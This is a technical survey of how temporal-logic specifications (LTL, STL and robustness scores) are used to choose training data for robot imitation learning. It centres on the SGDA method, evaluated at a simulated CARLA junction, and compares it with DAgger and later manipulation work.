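# Using formal specifications to choose training data for robot imitation learning

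## Imitation learning, temporal logic and the choice of training data

Imitation learning is a family of methods for programming a robot by example. A person or an existing controller, called the expert, performs a task while a computer records what the robot observes at each moment and which action follows. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called the policy, from observations to actions. Engineers have used imitation learning for driving, helicopter aerobatics and robot arms that follow spoken or written instructions, mostly because demonstrating the right behaviour for these tasks is easier than writing a controller by hand.

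Recordings of an expert contain actions but not the rules behind them. A driver who crosses a junction forty times without a collision produces forty records of steering and braking, none of which includes the rule "keep two metres away from other cars". Since about 2019, several research groups have written such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about order and time. They use the formulas to choose which situations the expert demonstrates, where the expert gives corrections, and which recordings stay in the training set. Judging whether this helps requires knowing how imitation learning fails without it.

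### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

In *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning*, Shah, DeCastro and colleagues (2023) used the driving simulator CARLA to simulate a car that has to go straight across a four-way junction while a second car may come from any other side and ignore the right of way. Their policy observes its own car's position, speed and acceleration, plus a noisy estimate of the other car's position and speed when that car is in line of sight. Their first data set held 200 expert crossings of about 450 time steps each, or roughly 90,000 pairs of observation and action.

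Behaviour cloning treats learning from these pairs as ordinary supervised learning. For each state the expert visited, the algorithm computes a loss between the policy's action and the expert's, such as the absolute or squared difference. It then adjusts the policy to minimise the average loss over all these states.

A cloned policy is trained only on states that the expert visited, but its own actions can take it to others. Supervised learning assumes that training examples and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Driving violates this assumption because each action affects the next observation. Suppose the expert always starts to brake 20 m before the junction and the cloned policy starts at 18 m. Ten metres from the junction, the car is now faster than it ever was at that point in the recordings. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next error is likely to be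 larger and to take the car further from the training data. After a few seconds, the car may be standing in the middle of the junction. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches by its own actions is called covariate shift. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the expected number of mistakes grows, in the worst case, with the square of the length of the run.

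### The DAgger loop

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. At the junction it works like this:

1. The expert drives a number of crossings, and behaviour cloning on these gives a first policy.
2. The policy drives. The algorithm records every state the car gets into, including those where it comes in too fast. (One such recorded run, from start to end, is a rollout.)
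3. The expert goes through the recorded states and gives, for each, the action that would have been right. For "ten metres out and too fast" the label might be "brake hard".
4. The algorithm adds the newly labelled states to the old data, throws nothing away, and trains a new policy on everything.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the policy that does best on validation wins.

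The purpose of the procedure is to obtain labels like the one in step 3, which ordinary demonstrations would never produce because a careful expert never arrives too fast. In step 2, the expert can optionally take the controls for a fraction of the time that shrinks each round, because early policies are bad and, left alone, wander into states that no later policy will ever see. But in the experiments of Ross and colleagues, giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert, and it beat the earlier methods on both.

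This loop is hard to run because someone has to label every state and a half-trained policy has to control the robot. Later versions therefore query the expert only when some number crosses a threshold. The number may measure uncertainty (how far several networks trained for the same job disagree), risk (an estimate of whether the task can still succeed from the current state) or novelty (how poorly a separate network, trained to reproduce familiar observations, reproduces the current one). A recent example is *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025). When its uncertainty is high, the robot presents the action it plans, and the teacher confirms it, corrects it, or relabels it as the right action for some other goal. The answers show at which levels of uncertainty the plans fail, and the algorithm adjusts the threshold to maintain a target that the user sets, such as a minimum success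 rate. The method suits choices among ready-made skills such as grasping or pushing, which come slowly enough for a person to judge, but not moment-to-moment steering.

None of these query rules refers to a traffic rule. After hundreds of calm crossings, a policy may have low measured uncertainty even when it pulls out in front of another car.

### How a low average error coexists with broken rules

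A policy can have a small average error and still break rules that the expert kept, because the loss weighs every time step equally, while a collision can depend on very few of them. Suppose the other car cuts across in one crossing out of 20, and avoiding a collision then depends on 20 time steps in which the expert brakes fully. With 450 steps per crossing, those 20 steps are 0.2% of the data. A policy that never brakes in those steps but matches the expert everywhere else has a mean absolute brake error of about 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that brakes in time but is off by 0.01 at every step has an error more than four times as large.

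Practitioners know this and often rebalance their data. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) sorted their data into eight bins by steering angle and sampled equally from each. This gives more weight to sharp turns, but not specifically to near-collisions on a straight road. Their experiments in CARLA also revealed a second reason for the mismatch. Two policies with identical prediction error could drive very differently, and the order of the errors explains much of the difference. Small steering errors that alternate left and right make the car wobble around the expert's path, while errors of the same size that all point left take it off the road, even though the average absolute error is the same in both cases.

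Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on longer routes and added that the loss is a crude measure even at a single step. At the junction, if the expert brakes at 0.5, then 0.3 and 0.7 count as equally wrong, though only one of them may end in a crash. Across 82 driving models they correlated several error measures on recorded data with a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Two measures that had looked good in the 2018 study reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56. Their own measure, which gives more weight to the steps where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69, and 0.80 with a costlier estimate of the uncertainty. So error on recorded data does carry some information about driving, and more if one weights the right steps. (The 82 models are variants of a single architecture,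 many of them the same network at different stages of training, so the exact figures may not carry over to other designs.)

The same pattern appears in the junction experiment, which compared ways of choosing training data. Shah and colleagues trained four policies in the same way, each on additional crossings selected by a different method. The policies' average errors on held-out expert data were close, between 0.059 and 0.072. In 20 of the test situations, the expert had braked abruptly and collided without coming to a halt. When the policies drove in these situations, one produced the same outcome in 45% of them and the other three in none. Twenty situations is a small sample, but the average error barely reflects a difference of this kind.

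### Writing the rule down: LTL and STL

A rule like "never collide" is a statement about a whole trajectory, so it needs a language in which whole trajectories are true or false. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into the design of computer systems in 1977, is the oldest of those in use here. It starts from facts that hold or fail at each time step, such as *crash*, *entered*, *clear* and *across*. The usual connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine them, and four operators place them in time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field, define them as follows:

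- *next* A: A holds at the following time step.
- *eventually* A: A holds now or at some later step.
- *always* A: A holds now and at every later step.
- A *until* B: B becomes true at some step, and A holds at all steps before that.

The junction rules could be written as (always not *crash*) and (not *entered* until *clear*) and (eventually *across*). A formula like this is a specification, and every trajectory either satisfies it or violates it. Because "until" requires its second part to become true at some point, even a car that waits correctly violates the specification if the junction never clears.

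LTL cannot express distances or times in seconds, so somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as *clear*, and "eventually" sets no deadline. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) for real-valued quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a reading with a threshold, as in "distance ≥ 2 m", and its temporal operators carry a time window, as in "always, from 0 to 10 s, distance ≥ 2 m". Operators can be nested. For example, "always, from 0 to 30 s: if distance < 5 m, then eventually, within 1 s, speed ≤ 0.5 m/s" requires the car to nearly stop within a second whenever the other car gets close.

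### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict discards a lot. As Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, point out, it does not separate a reading just beyond the limit from one far beyond it, which is awkward when sensors are noisy and the threshold itself was partly a guess. STL therefore has a second, numerical reading. The robustness of a trajectory is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. The idea goes back to Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. One computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

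| Formula | Robustness at time *t* |
|---|---|
| reading ≥ *c* | the reading at *t*, minus *c* |
| reading ≤ *c* | *c*, minus the reading at *t* |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A, in a window | the minimum of A's robustness over the window |
| eventually A, in a window | the maximum of A's robustness over the window |
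| A until B, in a window | for each moment in the window, the smaller of B's robustness there and A's lowest robustness up to then; of these values, the largest |

"Always" is thus an "and" applied across time, and "eventually" is an "or" applied the same way. These rules have hardly changed since. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the same minima and maxima.

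Suppose the distance to the other car is 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1 m at three successive steps, and the formula is "always at least 2 m". The margins are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 m. The robustness of the trajectory is the smallest margin, +0.1 m, so the trajectory satisfies the formula with 10 cm to spare. If the last distance is 1.8 m instead, its margin is −0.2 m, and the robustness of the whole trajectory is also −0.2 m, however large the other two margins are.

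A looser rule is "at every step, keep at least 2 m away or go no faster than 0.5 m/s". At a step where the car is 1.8 m away and moving at 0.2 m/s, the margins are −0.2 for distance and +0.3 for speed. The margin for an "or" is the larger of the two, so the step passes with +0.3.

Unlike an average loss, robustness is a minimum, so one bad step out of 450 determines the score. That step is also where the rule was closest to failing, which makes robustness useful for finding rare dangerous moments. By a theorem that Donzé and Maler restate, if the robustness is +0.1 m, no change of less than 0.1 m in the distance readings can alter the verdict. But if the range sensor is off by 30 cm, a score of +0.1 m does not establish whether the rule was satisfied.

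Robustness also has limitations. A car that passes the other at 2.1 m once gets the same score as one that stays at 2.1 m for the whole crossing. For "eventually" formulas, Donzé and Maler draw three signals with equal robustness, although one stays above the threshold for much of the window and another very nearly misses the deadline. They define a separate "time robustness" for how far events can shift before the verdict changes. The score also depends on the choice of units. The 0.3 above is in metres per second and the −0.2 in metres, but the rules compare them without regard to units. Converting the distances to centimetres never turns a pass into a failure, but it can change which requirement sets the score, and therefore which of two recordings looks better. Donzé and Maler count a score of exactly zero as satisfied, while *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic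 Control* (2020) requires a value above zero.

### Checking a policy against a formula

Three kinds of tools apply a specification to a robot, and they differ greatly in how much they establish. A monitor is a program that checks whether a single trajectory satisfies the formula, and often computes the robustness as well. Its result applies only to that trajectory. *RTAMT* (2020) describes a monitor for STL that supports both past and future temporal operators.

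Falsification is an optimisation search for a situation in which the policy violates its specification. The search varies, for example, the other car's starting distance and speed, simulates the crossing, reads the robustness from a monitor, and moves towards settings where it is lower. A situation with robustness below zero is a counterexample. The search needs a numerical value because a bare "satisfied" would give it no direction. As Manganaris and colleagues stress, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists, since the search may have missed the situations where the policy fails.

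Verification is a proof that the policy satisfies the specification from every starting state in a given set, under a stated model of the car and its surroundings. It is the strongest of these results and the hardest to obtain, because neural networks are difficult to analyse. The proof applies only to the model, which may not match the real junction.

### Where a formula can act on the data

A formula can be used to choose the situation before the learner or the expert starts driving. DAgger and its descendants mostly train on whatever situations arise. If the other car enters the junction out of turn in one crossing out of fifty, about one rollout in fifty will contain that event, and the expert's corrections for it will be just as rare. Shah and colleagues distinguish between choosing *when* to hand over to the expert, as the DAgger family does, and choosing *where* the car drives, which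 a specification can help with. In their junction, the other car's starting side, distance, manoeuvre and speed limits are all adjustable. Adjusting them requires an environment that can be set up at will, usually a simulator.

A specification can also select which moments the expert labels. The learner drives, a monitor checks the rollout, and the expert corrects the stretch where the distance fell below 2 m, or the few seconds before it. This is still roughly DAgger, with a rule in place of an uncertainty threshold, and it still needs an expert available to give labels. A verifier can replace the monitor and return situations where it fails to prove that the learner meets the specification.

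Finally, a formula can sort existing recordings, so no new driving is necessary. One can drop the crossings with negative robustness, or keep them all and give those with higher robustness more weight in training. But sorting cannot supply a situation that nobody recorded, and if every recording of a cut-in violates the formula, a strict filter removes all the cut-ins.

In all of these cases the learning algorithm can stay unchanged, which separates them from two other uses of temporal logic in imitation learning. One adds the formula to the training loss, which then penalizes low robustness as well as difference from the expert's action. Manganaris and colleagues cite a 2020 system by Innes and Ramamoorthy that used this method to teach a real PR-2 robot to pour. The penalty has to be differentiable so that training can follow its slope. The other use applies the formula while the robot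 is running. Some policies generate a movement by refining it step by step, and the slope of the robustness can steer that refinement. Some planners exclude any action that leads away from satisfying the formula. In this second use, the robot must be able to evaluate the formula's terms as it runs. A formula that only selects data has neither restriction. For example, it can use the exact distance between the two cars, which is available in the simulator and which the trained policy does not need.

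The drawback is that the specification influences the policy only indirectly. A penalty in the loss pushes the policy towards the rule even where the expert broke it, whereas selected data shows whatever the expert did in the selected situations. If the expert hits the other car there, a good imitator will learn to hit it too. Shah and colleagues wanted this, because their motivating case is a model of a student driver that includes the student's mistakes. They use their formulas to find the situations in which the student and the model have different outcomes.

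## Choosing driving situations by their outcome: Specification-Guided Data Aggregation

The method Shah and colleagues tested at the CARLA junction is called Specification-Guided Data Aggregation (SGDA). Like DAgger, it alternates between letting the learner drive and collecting more data from the expert. But whereas DAgger's expert labels the states the learner reached, SGDA uses the learner's rollouts only to help pick situations, and the expert then drives each one from start to finish. These expert runs go into the training set. A situation is one setting of everything adjustable at the junction, including the learner's starting distance and the other car's behaviour.

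The training data therefore still has no label for "ten metres out and too fast" unless the expert also gets into that state. SGDA changes the mix of events, so that emergency stops and crashes make up more of the data than they would in randomly drawn crossings. Shah and colleagues present this as a way to combat covariate shift, though it does so only indirectly. They also suggest combining SGDA with DAgger variants.

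### Outcome classes

The user begins by writing a few properties that each run either has or lacks. Suppose there are two, "no collision" (A) and "never above the speed limit" (B). Every run then belongs to exactly one of four classes:

- A and B: the car neither collides nor speeds.
- not A, and B: it collides without speeding.
- A, and not B: it speeds without colliding.
- not A, and not B: it speeds and collides.

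A third property splits each of these in two, so *l* properties give 2^*l* classes. Shah and colleagues call the whole set a semantic trajectory partition. It is semantic because it separates runs by what happened rather than by where the car was. Two crossings along almost the same path fall into different classes if the car clips another car in one and just misses it in the other, while two quite different crashes can share a class.

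The class depends on the driver as well as the situation. In the same situation, the expert may stop in time while the learner hits the other car. SGDA looks for situations where the expert's and learner's classes differ.

### Searching for the rare classes

Each round starts with a search in which only the learner drives, so it costs computing time but no expert time. In the CARLA experiment, the learner drove 200 situations per round. The algorithm drew the first 100 uniformly at random, and found the other 100 by repeating four steps:

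1. Choose an outcome class as the target.
2. Choose a situation that looks likely to produce it.
3. Let the learner drive, and file the run under the class it actually falls into, whether or not that was the target.
4. Update the score of every class.

For step 1, SGDA uses the upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way to divide attempts among options whose value is uncertain. Each class has a value Q, the number of runs in the largest class minus the number in this one, so a class with few runs has a high Q. The rule adds a bonus to Q that shrinks as SGDA makes more attempts on the class. The usual form of the score is Q + *c*·√(ln *t* / *n*), where *n* counts the attempts on this class, *t* counts all attempts, and the constant *c* sets the size of the bonus.

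The bonus is there because some classes are very hard or impossible to produce. Suppose the largest class holds 60 runs, and the search has tried and failed 25 times to get a run with both speeding and a collision. This class has a Q of 60. A second class, "collision without speeding", holds 10 runs after 5 attempts, so its Q is 50. After 40 attempts overall, *c* = 1 gives scores of 60.4 and 50.9, and the search keeps trying for the first class. With *c* = 30, the scores are 71.5 and 75.8, and it switches to the second. The constant matters a lot because Q is a count of runs and can be large. Shah and colleagues list this balance among the settings a user has to choose.

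Step 2 uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate. Here, each evaluation is one simulated crossing. The optimiser fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the robustness of the target class in each situation tried so far. The model predicts the robustness in untried situations and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The optimiser then picks a situation where the predicted robustness is high or the uncertainty is large. Near misses can therefore guide the search before the first crash occurs.

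An optimiser like this easily finds one crash and then keeps producing slight variations of it. To discourage this, Shah and colleagues add a term to the robustness whenever a run falls in the target class. The term grows with the distance between the new trajectory and the nearest earlier one in that class, so a new kind of crash scores higher than a near-copy of an earlier one.

### Selecting situations for the expert

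The search leaves 200 situations, and the expert drives 100 of them. The selection favours outcome classes on which the expert and learner disagreed in the previous round. For each class, let N be the number of situations in which the expert, the learner or both ended up in that class, and let M be the number in which both did. The selection weight of the class is 1 − M/N, or 1 if N is zero.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with 20 situations. In ten of them the expert neither collided nor sped. The learner did the same in eight and collided without speeding in the other two. In the remaining ten, the expert both collided and sped. The learner did the same in five of these and sped without colliding in the other five. The weights work out as follows, with the last column dividing each by their sum, 2.7:

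| Outcome class | N | M | Weight 1 − M/N | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, no speeding | 10 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Collision, no speeding | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| No collision, speeding | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Collision and speeding | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

A disagreement counts against both classes involved. The two runs in which only the learner collided lower the clean class's match rate to 8 out of 10. They also give "collision, no speeding" the maximum weight, although the expert never produced that outcome. This is sensible, since the learner needs more data on situations where it crashes and the expert doesn't. But the maximum weight is based on only two runs, and a class that neither the expert nor the learner has reached gets the same weight with no evidence.

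Shah and colleagues do not fully specify how they sample situations, and this affects the result considerably. They normalise the weights and then sample from the pool "weighted by this distribution", which could mean drawing a class first and then a situation within it, or giving every situation the weight of its class. Suppose 120 of the 200 situations in the pool lead to clean runs, 20 to only a collision, 40 to only speeding and 20 to both. Drawing the class first would give 37 of the 100 selections to the collision-only class and 7 to the clean class. The pool has only 20 collision-only situations, so some would have to repeat. Weighting each situation would instead give the collision-only class about 21 selections and the clean class about 26.

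The weights also lag by a round. They compare the expert's runs with runs the learner made before it trained on that expert data, so some of the disagreements may already be gone. In the first round there are no earlier expert runs to compare, so the algorithm selects at random from the pool. The CARLA experiment had only two rounds of data aggregation, so the weights influenced one batch of 100 expert runs out of a final training set of 400. Shah and colleagues report no test of the search without the weights, so their results do not separate the contributions of the two.

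### The experiment at the junction

The two experts were CARLA's built-in autopilot and a neural network. Shah and colleagues had trained the network on two hours of a person driving through the simulated junction with a steering wheel and pedal. They had told the person to cross as quickly as possible and to avoid collisions where possible. A learner trained with the network as its expert imitated the person only indirectly, but the network can drive hundreds of new situations on demand.

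The human-trained network only drove straight across, while the autopilot drove straight, turned left and turned right, for a total of four experiments. In the two turning experiments, the learner controlled only the throttle and the autopilot steered. The learner was a small network with three layers of 256 units, trained by behaviour cloning in every case.

Three STL properties defined the classes, and each came with a number for the optimiser:

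- *No collision.* The number is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run.
- *No halt.* The car never comes to a complete stop. The number is its lowest speed.
- *No abrupt braking.* The car never brakes with more than 40% of its maximum force. The number is the strongest braking during the run.

The verdict and the number for the first property don't always match. Hitting any object counts as a collision, but the number measures only the distance to the other car. A car that drives into a lamp post violates the property even if the measured distance is large, so the number doesn't help the optimiser find such runs.

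Three properties give eight classes. Each method started from the same kind of data, 200 expert runs in uniformly drawn situations, and added two batches of 100. Shah and colleagues compared SGDA with three simpler ways of choosing the additional situations:

- *Uniform* sampling draws them at random, like the initial data.
- *Single specification* joins the three properties into one formula, "no collision and no halt and no abrupt braking", and searches for violations of it.
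- *Individual properties* divides the search budget equally among the three properties and looks for violations of each one separately.

Both search-based alternatives used Bayesian optimisation with the same bonus for new kinds of runs and the same budget of 200 simulated crossings per round, so the comparison mainly tests the choice of search target.

In each experiment, the expert drove 500 test situations, with at least 20 runs in every class, and the trained learner then drove the same situations. The main measure is the match rate, the share of situations in which the learner and the expert end in the same class.

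### Match rates

These are the match rates for the human-trained expert. The last row averages all 500 runs and is computed from the rows above it.

| Outcome of the expert's run | Test runs | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, halt or abrupt braking | 197 | 94% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Abrupt braking only | 20 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
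| Halt only | 44 | 52% | 41% | 14% | 23% |
| Halt and abrupt braking | 65 | 78% | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| Collision only | 20 | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| Collision and abrupt braking | 20 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collision and halt | 94 | 80% | 61% | 79% | 66% |
| Collision, halt and abrupt braking | 40 | 23% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **All runs** | **500** | **76%** | **66%** | **68%** | **61%** |

SGDA's advantage comes almost entirely from the less common outcomes. On uneventful crossings, all four methods are within three points of each other and SGDA is last. It also does eight points worse than the single-specification search on crossings where the expert brakes hard, stops and avoids a collision.

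The training data explains that loss. In the data collected by the single-specification search, 53% of the expert runs were of this kind and 38% were uneventful, leaving 9% for the other six classes. The formula "no collision and no halt and no abrupt braking" fails when any part of it fails, and the optimiser found many situations that made it fail in much the same way. With SGDA, 24% of the runs were of this kind and 35% were uneventful, leaving 41% for the other six classes. SGDA's advantage over the single-specification search comes mostly from this broader coverage, because a falsifier is good at finding a single violation but an imitator needs examples of every kind.

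The overall rates depend on the composition of the test set. Three of the eight classes contain exactly 20 runs, the guaranteed minimum, so uniform sampling alone would probably have produced fewer. Without those three classes, the rates are 78% for SGDA, 74% for the single specification, 70% for individual properties and 67% for uniform sampling. The order stays almost the same, but SGDA's lead over the single-specification search halves. The benefit in typical traffic is therefore probably smaller than the 76% suggests, and the individual rows are more useful for judging performance on rare events.

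The autopilot experiments had similar results. The next table gives the overall match rate, computed in the same way, and then the test loss, which is the average error on held-out expert runs.

| Expert and manoeuvre | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained, straight | 76%, 0.059 | 66%, 0.063 | 68%, 0.067 | 61%, 0.072 |
| Autopilot, straight | 75%, 0.044 | 67%, 0.057 | 58%, 0.067 | 55%, 0.049 |
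| Autopilot, left turn | 72%, 0.066 | 59%, 0.083 | 61%, 0.071 | 61%, 0.068 |
| Autopilot, right turn | 70%, 0.052 | 61%, 0.056 | 56%, 0.061 | 58%, 0.054 |

SGDA has the highest match rate and the lowest loss in all four experiments. Its match rate is 8 to 11 points higher than that of the best alternative, though which alternative comes second varies between experiments. Its loss is only slightly lower. When the autopilot drove straight, uniform sampling had the second-lowest loss but the lowest match rate.

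Across the 32 combinations of experiment and outcome, SGDA is alone in first place in 20, ties for first in 4 and is beaten in 8. Four of the eight losses are on uneventful crossings, one in each experiment. Shah and colleagues describe SGDA as often slightly less accurate on common outcomes, and for the left turn the gap was six to seven points (82% against 88% or 89%). The most surprising loss is on a right-turn outcome that SGDA should be good at, in which the autopilot collided, halted and braked abruptly. SGDA matched 28% of these runs, compared with 34% for individual properties and 39% for the single specification.

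Since all collisions count as the same, the outcomes match even if the expert grazes the other car at walking pace and the learner hits it at full speed. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the trajectories using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one trajectory in time to line it up with the other as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining distances. SGDA's learners stayed closest to the expert on average in all four experiments. But because of the stretching, a learner that follows the expert's path two seconds late can still score well, even though two seconds at a junction may determine whether there is a crash.

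### How reliable the differences are

The tables in the 2023 paper contain one number per method, and Shah and colleagues mention neither repeated training runs with different random seeds nor error bars. Two kinds of chance could therefore affect the results. One is the choice of test situations. With 500 of them, the standard error of an overall match rate is about two points, too small to explain leads of 8 to 20 points. In a class with 20 runs it is about eleven points, so a result of 50% against 40%, or ten runs against eight, is not evidence of a difference between methods. The result for "collision and abrupt braking", nine runs against none, is harder to explain by the choice of test situations.

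The other kind of variation comes from chance in training, through the network's random starting values, the randomly drawn situations and the path of the search. Testing one trained network on more situations does not reduce it. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) gives a rough idea of its size, although the tasks are different. It compared ways of choosing demonstrations for simulated robots and trained every policy with at least five seeds. In several settings, the standard error over five seeds was three points or more, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about seven points between single runs. An eight-point lead from one training run per method would therefore be unconvincing if it occurred once, but it is more credible here because SGDA came first in all four experiments, with two different experts. The exact size of the lead remains uncertain, as do most of the differences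 within single classes, including the loss on the right turn.

### A faithful copy of a bad driver

The human-trained expert collided in 174 of the 500 test runs, although the guaranteed minimum per class raises that share somewhat. A run in which the learner crashes too counts as a success in the match rate, and about 112 of SGDA's 381 matches are crashes. A learner that behaved exactly like the expert in the 326 runs without a collision and avoided every crash would be a much better driver, but its match rate would be 65%, below SGDA's and slightly below those of the two other search-based methods.

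This fits the aim of modelling a particular driver, mistakes included, but it limits what the results can show about safety. SGDA uses "no collision" only to sort runs, and the learner obeys the rule only as far as the expert does. Training a safer robot with the same search requires either an expert that handles the rare situations well or a further step that removes the bad runs.

A formula can also supply the correct behaviour. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, start from an existing traffic scene, either a sample from a generative model or a recording with a planner's path for the car under test. They alter the movements so that, for example, another car cuts in. An STL specification describes both the attack and the response of the car under test, such as the minimum time gap it must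 leave to the car ahead. An optimiser first computes the attack against a car that does not react. It then holds the attack fixed and computes the response, which may depend on the attacker only once the attack begins. A monitor checks the result against the same specification. The computed response serves as the training label, where SGDA would use a run by the expert.

Fine-tuning a learned driving planner on these scenes lowered its failure rate in critical situations. Zeng and colleagues found that the size of the gain depended on the time gap that one clause of the specification required in the response, not on which generator produced the scenes. This again supports the point that how well the car handles a dangerous situation depends on the response shown in the training data, so finding the situation is not enough. Using a formula for the response avoids copying a bad expert, but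 whoever writes the specification must know what a good response looks like, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ten properties, 1,024 classes

A budget of 200 crossings suits three properties, which give eight classes and an average of 25 crossings per class. Five properties give 32 classes and about six crossings each. Ten properties give 1,024 classes, so at least 824 would stay empty after 200 runs. Nearly all classes would then have the same high Q, so the upper-confidence-bound rule could barely distinguish between them. The selection weights would also be less useful, because every class that neither the expert nor the learner has reached gets weight 1.

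A driving specification could easily need ten properties to cover speed limits, lane keeping, right of way, traffic lights, distances and comfort. Many combinations of these properties would be impossible or pointless, but the algorithm can identify them only by trying them.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge this growth and say that SGDA's computing overhead is linear in the number of classes, and therefore exponential in the number of properties. Some of this overhead is avoidable, because checking each of the ten properties once is enough to identify a run's class. Updating 1,024 scores also takes trivial computation compared with simulating a crossing in CARLA. The main constraint is the limited number of runs, and faster software for checking formulas would not change that.

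Their remedy is to let the user weight the properties. Each property gets a number between 0 and 1, and its negation gets 1 minus that number. The weight of a class is the product. In their example the user cares mostly about collisions, so "no collision" gets 0.1 and "no speeding" gets 0.6:

| Outcome class | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, no speeding | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Collision, no speeding | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
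| No collision, speeding | 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Collision and speeding | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |

The algorithm multiplies the Q of each class by its weight, so the search concentrates on collisions. Weights can strongly affect a large partition. If a user gives the preferred value of each of ten properties a weight of 0.9, the class with all ten preferred values gets 0.35 of the total weight, and the ten classes that differ from it in one property together get another 0.39. These eleven classes, out of 1,024, have about three quarters of the weight, and eleven classes are manageable with 200 runs.

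But the products are restrictive. A user might want to study "collision with abrupt braking" and "neither" and ignore the two mixed cases. No choice of weights does this, because the product of the two wanted classes' weights always equals the product of the two unwanted classes' weights. The weights also affect only the search, not the selection. An unimportant class in which the learner always disagrees with the expert still gets a selection weight of 1, and any runs from it in the pool may still take up the expert's time. Shah and colleagues describe this scheme but report no experiment with it. For now, it is safest to treat SGDA as a method for a handful of carefully chosen properties. They did examine how it copes when one of these is badly chosen or very rarely violated, by varying the braking threshold.

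### Work since 2023

No paper seems to have extended SGDA or repeated its experiment. In January 2026, lead author Ameesh Shah's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed the 2023 paper only as a preprint and included no later title that continues it. *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) also uses STL to decide where to add data, but concentrates on counterexamples.

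Work on imitation learning in CARLA has mostly dealt with rare events without formulas. *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs* (2024) proposes adding generated counterfactual examples of rare and critical events to the training data. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), leading methods train on short route segments with one scripted event each and repeat the rare ones more often. This raises their share of the data but adds no new situations, and the paper calls it a limited remedy. It instead proposes a generator that places scripted events throughout the CARLA maps, producing more than 100,000 combinations of route and event. Because recording sensor data is resource-intensive, the data scaling experiments used only 8,000 of them. Outcome classes could be one basis for choosing which 8,000 to record.

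The recent work most similar to SGDA is in robot manipulation, where researchers choose starting positions from the policy's own failures. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a real robot arm that inserts a pen into a holder, puts a nut on a peg and threads a rope through two clips. The experiments showed that failures can cluster. One policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, but 95% of its failures came from 25% of the starting positions. The method restarts some episodes exactly where the policy just failed and starts the rest as far as possible from every position already tried. In effect, it uses a single property, "the task succeeded", and replaces SGDA's search over outcome classes with even coverage of the starting positions.

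The evaluation used 2,550 held-out episodes, and the operator did not know which policy was running. At the end, the full system led a DAgger variant with uniformly drawn starting positions by 34, 10 and 16 percentage points on the three tasks. Part of this lead comes from a second network that chooses among the policy's proposed actions. In simulations that changed only how starting positions were chosen, average success over five seeds was still higher than with uniform sampling.

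SGDA has the expert drive whole runs, and one finding by Ankile and colleagues is relevant to that choice. When an operator takes over after a mistake, the recording shows how to recover but not how to avoid the mistake. Ankile and colleagues therefore had the operator return to the same starting position after serious mistakes and demonstrate the entire task. On the pen task, success after one round was 38% with these full demonstrations and 14% without. After two rounds the difference was gone (47% and 48%). Full runs from well-chosen starting points seem most valuable early on, when the learner has not yet seen how to do the task from there, and SGDA's two rounds fall within that period.

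Khanal and colleagues also distinguish several kinds of outcome, but they derive the kinds from data. Their program describes each failure by a few numbers, such as the object's position and orientation, its distance from the gripper and how far into the run the trouble began. It then groups similar failures, usually into two to six clusters, and requests the next demonstration for one of the largest. In ten simulated settings with 20 additional demonstrations each, this method had the highest average success rate, tying in one setting and leading the strongest competitor by an average of 2.8 points. In a preliminary ablation, most of the gain came from grouping the failures and spreading the demonstrations over the groups.

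Clustering avoids the exponential growth because the number of groups stays small however many rules there are, and nobody has to write a formula. But a cluster has no guaranteed meaning. It may mix collisions with harmless delays if both began in similar positions. Clusters also contain only failures, so they miss cases where the learner succeeded but the expert it should imitate would have failed. This is a serious gap for a model of a student driver, but it may not matter for a robot that only has to complete its task. Nobody appears to have compared formula-defined classes with clusters or plain failure labels with the same amount of expert time for each.

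## Collecting new data where the controller violates its specification

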